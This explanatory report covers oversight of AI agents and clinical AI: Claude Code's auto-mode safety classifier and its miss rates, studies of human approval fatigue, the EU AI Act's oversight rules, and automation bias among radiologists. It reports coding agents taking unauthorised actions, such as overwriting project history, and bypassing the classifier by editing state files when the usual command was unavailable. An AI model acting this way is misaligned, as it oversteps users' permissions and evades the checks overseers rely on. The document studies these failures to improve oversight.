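When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and returns control to the person. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the software ends the session instead.

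This differs from a mandatory gate, because a dangerous action that the classifier misses goes ahead without anybody seeing it. In Anthropic's March measurements, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to do more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%.

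Much of this trade-off comes from the second look. The quick decision alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

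With a 17% miss rate, a dangerous action can also go ahead before the three-block limit brings in a person. If an agent keeps trying dangerous actions and each miss is independent, the classifier has a 57% chance (0.83³) of blocking the first three and a 43% chance of letting at least one through. The real chance of a miss may be lower, because repeated attempts tend to resemble one another and the classifier may block them all.

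In its August post, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although auto mode stopped many more dangerous commands than human approvers did in the company's test. Auto mode also has a list of "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. Companies can add to this list, and if one adds deleting production data, a person has to run the command or leave auto mode, which comes close to mandatory human approval.

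### When the request leaves the limits open

The classifier did much worse on requests that left the agent's exact permissions unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 such requests to clean up branches or files, cancel jobs, or restart services. The goal was always clear, but the targets, reach or risk could be unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something.

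Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, of which 115 (81.0%) went ahead. By calculation, 51 of the 115 never reached the classifier, because the agent made the change by editing a file in the project. The classifier saw the other 91 unauthorised actions and missed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it saw.

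The 51 file edits show a weakness in the second tier. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, agents achieved the same effect by editing the file that recorded the system's state. Whether an action needs approval should therefore depend on what it does, regardless of which tool the agent uses.

The 81% and 17% rates are compatible because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult requests. Neither rate predicts how many errors another company would see.

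Yang and colleagues repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of three coding agents and found a likely reason for the misses:

| Agent | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 | 19 of 52 |
| Codex | 78 of 84 | 12 of 116 |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 | 15 of 49 |

Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked the agent to remove old experiment files, but the answer key allowed it to remove only that user's own files. A checker can't enforce a rule it doesn't have, and using a stronger checking model for Codex and Qwen Code did not reduce the number of actions missed.

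When Claude Code's checker judged the same actions again with one statement of the limits added to each request, it missed 2 of 24 unauthorised actions, down from 16, and blocked 2% of authorised actions, down from 42%. Codex and Qwen Code also improved, but still missed about a fifth or more of the unauthorised actions. When the three agents redid all the tasks with the limits stated, none attempted an unauthorised action in 384 runs.

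These results are a best case, because the researchers took the limits from the answer key and real users will forget some. They still suggest asking the user who gave the task, who may know the missing rule, rather than a colleague who approves requests from a queue and may not. The best time to ask is before the work starts, since a clear limit can prevent the bad action as well as help a checker block it.

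### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so being able to intervene can be enough. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

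These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Previous date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as employment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

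The July regulation could narrow the effect of Article 14, though it didn't change the article's wording. The Commission can now limit specific requirements, including those in Article 14, for products whose own rules protect people at least as well, and it must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Systems on the market before the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

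A separate proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices to the part of the Act where most high-risk duties don't apply directly (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025). The July regulation moved only machinery there.

An agent that works on ordinary business software is usually not a high-risk system under the Act. So even if Article 14 had been in force, it would not have required an approval gate at a company like PocketOS. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may impose their own duties.

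Medical-device rules already limit autonomous reading, because a maker can sell a tool only for the purpose its approval covers. Neither the EU nor the United States bans autonomous reading outright, and in the EU the approved purpose can include reporting without a radiologist. The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* describes ChestLink, a chest X-ray tool cleared in 2022. In September 2026, Vara received certification for a tool that can report normal breast-screening exams without direct review by a radiologist. The certification covers 32 European countries, according to Blake (2026) in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*. A screening programme can still decide to have radiologists read every scan.

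In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised autonomous eye screening, but its main categories for radiology AI cover software that assists a reader. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a tool, cleared in September 2026, that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. Newer tools draft the whole report. In June the FDA gave two of them "breakthrough" status, which speeds up its review but doesn't permit sale. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reports that both leave the draft for a radiologist to check.

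The FDA also refused to relax its checks on the assisting tools. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes a petition to let makers release some new radiology tools without prior review if they met certain conditions. The petition argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made a tool less safe or effective. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, answering that the correct diagnosis is often unknown when the radiologist sees the tool's output. With a screening mammogram, it may take a biopsy to find out whether the AI's mark was right. A radiologist's review therefore can't replace testing the tool before it goes on sale.

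## Do people catch the errors that are sent to them?

People catch some of these errors, but often far fewer than plans for human review assume. In one large test, paid software testers stopped about one in seven dangerous commands. In another, clinicians missed more treatments after an AI had declined to advise them than with no AI.

Most simulations of deferral assume that people judge deferred cases as well as they would without AI. Researchers collect the AI's and the clinicians' answers separately, then combine them by computer, using the clinician's answer wherever the AI would have deferred. The CoDoC results for breast screening came from this method. The formula for the review rate also depends on the reviewers' accuracy, and organisations may take that figure from people working without AI. If the handover makes reviewers less accurate, the result will be too optimistic.

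### What clinicians did when the AI deferred

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The team wrote up the cases of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient. An AI scored each condition from 0 to 100.

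Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician one of two versions of the AI. One showed all its scores, including misleading ones. The other replaced the misleading scores with "the model defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so this version deferred far more accurately than a real AI could. Clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before continuing.

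The table covers only the decisions on which the AI's score was misleading.

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Wrong advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong advice significantly lowered accuracy compared with no AI (p < 0.001) and increased both missed and unneeded treatments (p < 0.05 for each). When the AI withheld the advice, the remaining drop in accuracy was not statistically significant, but missed treatments were still significantly more common than with no AI (p < 0.05). Withholding the advice therefore removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. For these patients, a missed treatment may well be the worse mistake.

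The evidence for the rise in missed treatments has weaknesses. The preregistered main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which recovered almost completely, from 53% with wrong advice to 62% with deferral, compared with 63% with no AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% under deferral, but not significantly. Every clinician also saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with no AI. The comparison between the two versions of the AI is sounder because clinicians were randomly assigned to them, and the rates of missed treatments in the two groups were nearly identical.

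Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may take a deferral as a hint that the condition is absent, even after confirming that it isn't one. Alternatively, the conditions with visible scores may come to mind more easily, so clinicians think less about the hidden one. If so, the problem might not arise when an AI defers a whole case and shows nothing. In an earlier wildlife conservation experiment, people saw either all of the AI's input or none, and deferral reduced the harm from the AI's errors.

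Experience with AI may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points under deferral among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. The study was too small to test this difference for significance. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so something other than experience could explain the difference.

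Participants worked from written cases, so they could not examine the patient or order another test. A typical participant finished all nine cases in about 20 minutes, and a wrong answer could not harm anyone. Real responsibility might make clinicians more careful, or it might make them rely more on the AI. In practice, clinicians would also see misleading scores less often than in the study, where half of the patients in the AI part had at least one.

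### One dangerous command among many prompts

The study Anthropic published in August 2026 tested approval of an agent's actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

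Having a person check what the classifier lets through would barely have helped. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but part of it could have another cause, since testers who clicked through quickly may have seen more prompts and checked each one less. Anthropic does not report whether the number of prompts before the dangerous command was random.

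The study does not show how engineers behave on their own systems. The testers did not own the code and lost nothing by approving a bad command. An engineer whose customer database is at risk has more reason to check the command and is more likely to recognise the database's name. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The test commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a dangerous command in real use may look harmless unless the reviewer knows whose files it affects.

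Anthropic's data from real work support the same conclusion as the experiment, but more weakly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and Anthropic sells the product it was testing. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

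Developers' own accounts give little reason to expect much closer attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. High stakes alone therefore don't seem to make people check closely, although the survey relies on self-reports and its volunteers may not be typical.

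People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of these, while an AI reviewer blocked about 54% (both figures are calculated from the published differences).

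The gap between 60% and 13.6% probably has several causes, including how common the bad actions were. They made up more than a third of Yan's 18 prompts, while Anthropic's testers had a single dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. Radiologists have a similar problem. Harvard researcher Jeremy Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that people miss more targets when those targets are rarer. A real coding session is probably closer to Anthropic's test in this respect.

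### Why people accept commands and reject plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The planted commands are much better evidence that people weren't reading the prompts than the 97% approval rate is, since a careful reviewer would also approve most prompts.

One likely reason for the gap is that a plan gives the reviewer more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the designs of approval systems and finds that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information. Most prompts in products show a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever is in that script. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review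 contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these cases, and the prompts were too uninformative in 31, with some overlap.

Users can also easily ask for a better plan by rejecting one before work starts, but rejecting a command halfway through may stall the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others. They recommend that tools let users reject a single action without ruling out the whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may come from fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had already written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

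Many rejections may be about the approach or the amount of work, so the 39% doesn't show that people catch dangerous steps in plans. To compare the two kinds of review fairly, researchers would have to plant the same dangerous action in a plan and in a single prompt, and count how often people stop it in each case.

### Radiologists who see wrong advice

A radiologist usually sees the AI's answer alongside the scan, which creates a risk of automation bias. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI's marks. On 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also made slightly fewer fixations per second on these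 images (0.44, down from 0.47).

Readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, so false marks did not mislead them in the same way. Both changes may have occurred because readers had become less willing to recall anyone by the second round. The study could not rule this out because it had no group that read twice without AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience of working with AI and used only one company's tool.

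A French experiment also suggests that mammogram readers are better at correcting false alarms than misses. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers and could see the marks made by the first reader, which was either an AI or a radiologist. They corrected 193 of 394 false positives (49%) but only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). A false mark gives the reader a specific place to check, while finding a missed cancer means searching the whole image. The readers in the Aberdeen GEMINI study, who dismissed more than half of the AI's extra flags, also had specific places to check.

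Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a second reader overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a radiologist, so the readers did not generally defer to the machine. But they did not overturn enough of the AI's extra false alarms to make up for them, and final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%). The second readers also dismissed 13 correct marks on cancers.

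Other studies deliberately altered the AI's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known one, from 2023, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A newer study by Filippo Pesapane's group in Milan used smaller errors, shifting 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the six radiologists followed the wrong advice about a third of the time. They followed it about half as often when heatmaps marked the areas the AI had relied on, but the heatmaps always came in the last of three rounds, after the readers had already seen the same cases twice.

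Such experiments include far more AI errors than a good tool makes, so they can't show how often patients would be affected. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) gives a better indication because it reports a randomised trial with an accurate AI. In 5,264 AI-assisted readings, pathologists corrected 477 of the mistakes they had made alone. They replaced a right answer with the AI's wrong one in only 12 readings (0.2%).

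The figure is low mainly because the AI was accurate. It was wrong in just 120 readings. The pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of these and did not follow the AI in the other 27. In 81 of the 93, they had already been wrong without the AI, so it misled them in 12. Even if they had been right alone in all 27, they gave up a right answer in 12 of 39 cases, or 31%. That is close to the rate in Milan, so an accurate AI may do little harm overall even though its rare mistakes remain persuasive.

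Time pressure can make errors larger when people follow wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth when time was short.

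### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Cutting the number of prompts isn't enough, though asking for fewer, larger decisions is a sensible response to fatigue. In Yan's experiment, a third group wrote standing rules in advance, such as "never" or "ask" for deletions. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.0, but blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the bad actions when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 bad actions that went ahead.

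What reviewers see and when they see it may matter more. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show the exact changes to files, less often approve four sensitive types of action without close review. But careful people may be more likely to inspect diffs, so this doesn't prove that showing diffs makes people more careful. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared checks during a task with a single check at the end. Checks during the task cut completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of the 48 participants preferred them. These results don't show whether people catch more errors that way.

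Many radiologists recommend an independent first reading. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls it the easiest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. The Milan experiment gives this recommendation little support. Readers followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making their own reading and in 33.9% when they saw it afterward, a difference of four cases in 180.

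The same person can still change the answer to match wrong advice. Forbidding changes would lose the benefit of good advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents sometimes revised their reading after the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, and at other times because they trusted the AI more than themselves. A hospital could instead lock the first reading and send disagreements with the AI to a second radiologist, as screening programmes do when two readers disagree. The locked reading should include what to do next as well as the finding. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents who had put a case in the right category still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate 19.4% of the time.

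Clearer deferral messages have had disappointing results so far. Clinicians in the deferral experiment had to pick the correct meaning of a deferral before they could continue, and they still missed more treatments. But in the French study, telling second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a person raised the rate at which they corrected errors from 13.6% to 19.1%. A deferral message might work better if it stated how often similar patients have the condition, or if the software hid the other scores until the clinician had decided. Jabbour and colleagues did not test either idea.

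Planted test cases are the best way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. Anthropic's experiment was such a test, and it revealed a problem that the approval rate could not. Wolfe's point about rarity suggests that planting errors may also make reviewers more attentive, because it makes errors more common, but this is less certain. Judging one reviewer requires many planted errors. Someone who catches 18 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so it makes sense to pool results across a team first. Planted commands must be unable to run, and planted scans must stay out of real patients' records.

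An easier check is to monitor how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and AI executive, told Knowable Magazine that if someone accepts 99 of 100 results from a tool that is 95% accurate, "we go talk to that rad". That follow-up is justified, because a tool with that accuracy has only about a 4% chance of making at most one mistake in 100 cases. But a radiologist who agrees 95% of the time could still be rejecting correct results and accepting errors, and detecting this requires cases with known answers.

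Training needs to cover specific weaknesses, because general awareness doesn't seem to help. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Kottler wants radiologists to learn, for example, that a particular tool is often wrong when the patient has moved in the scanner. No study here shows how much such training would help, and more than a quarter of the physicians in a 2026 American Medical Association survey had received no training about AI.

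Even well-trained readers may not notice when a tool they trust gets worse. In an editorial on the eye-tracking study, which Hall quotes, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser warns that this could happen after a software update to the AI or the mammography machine. Clauser advises each hospital to test its AI regularly on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.
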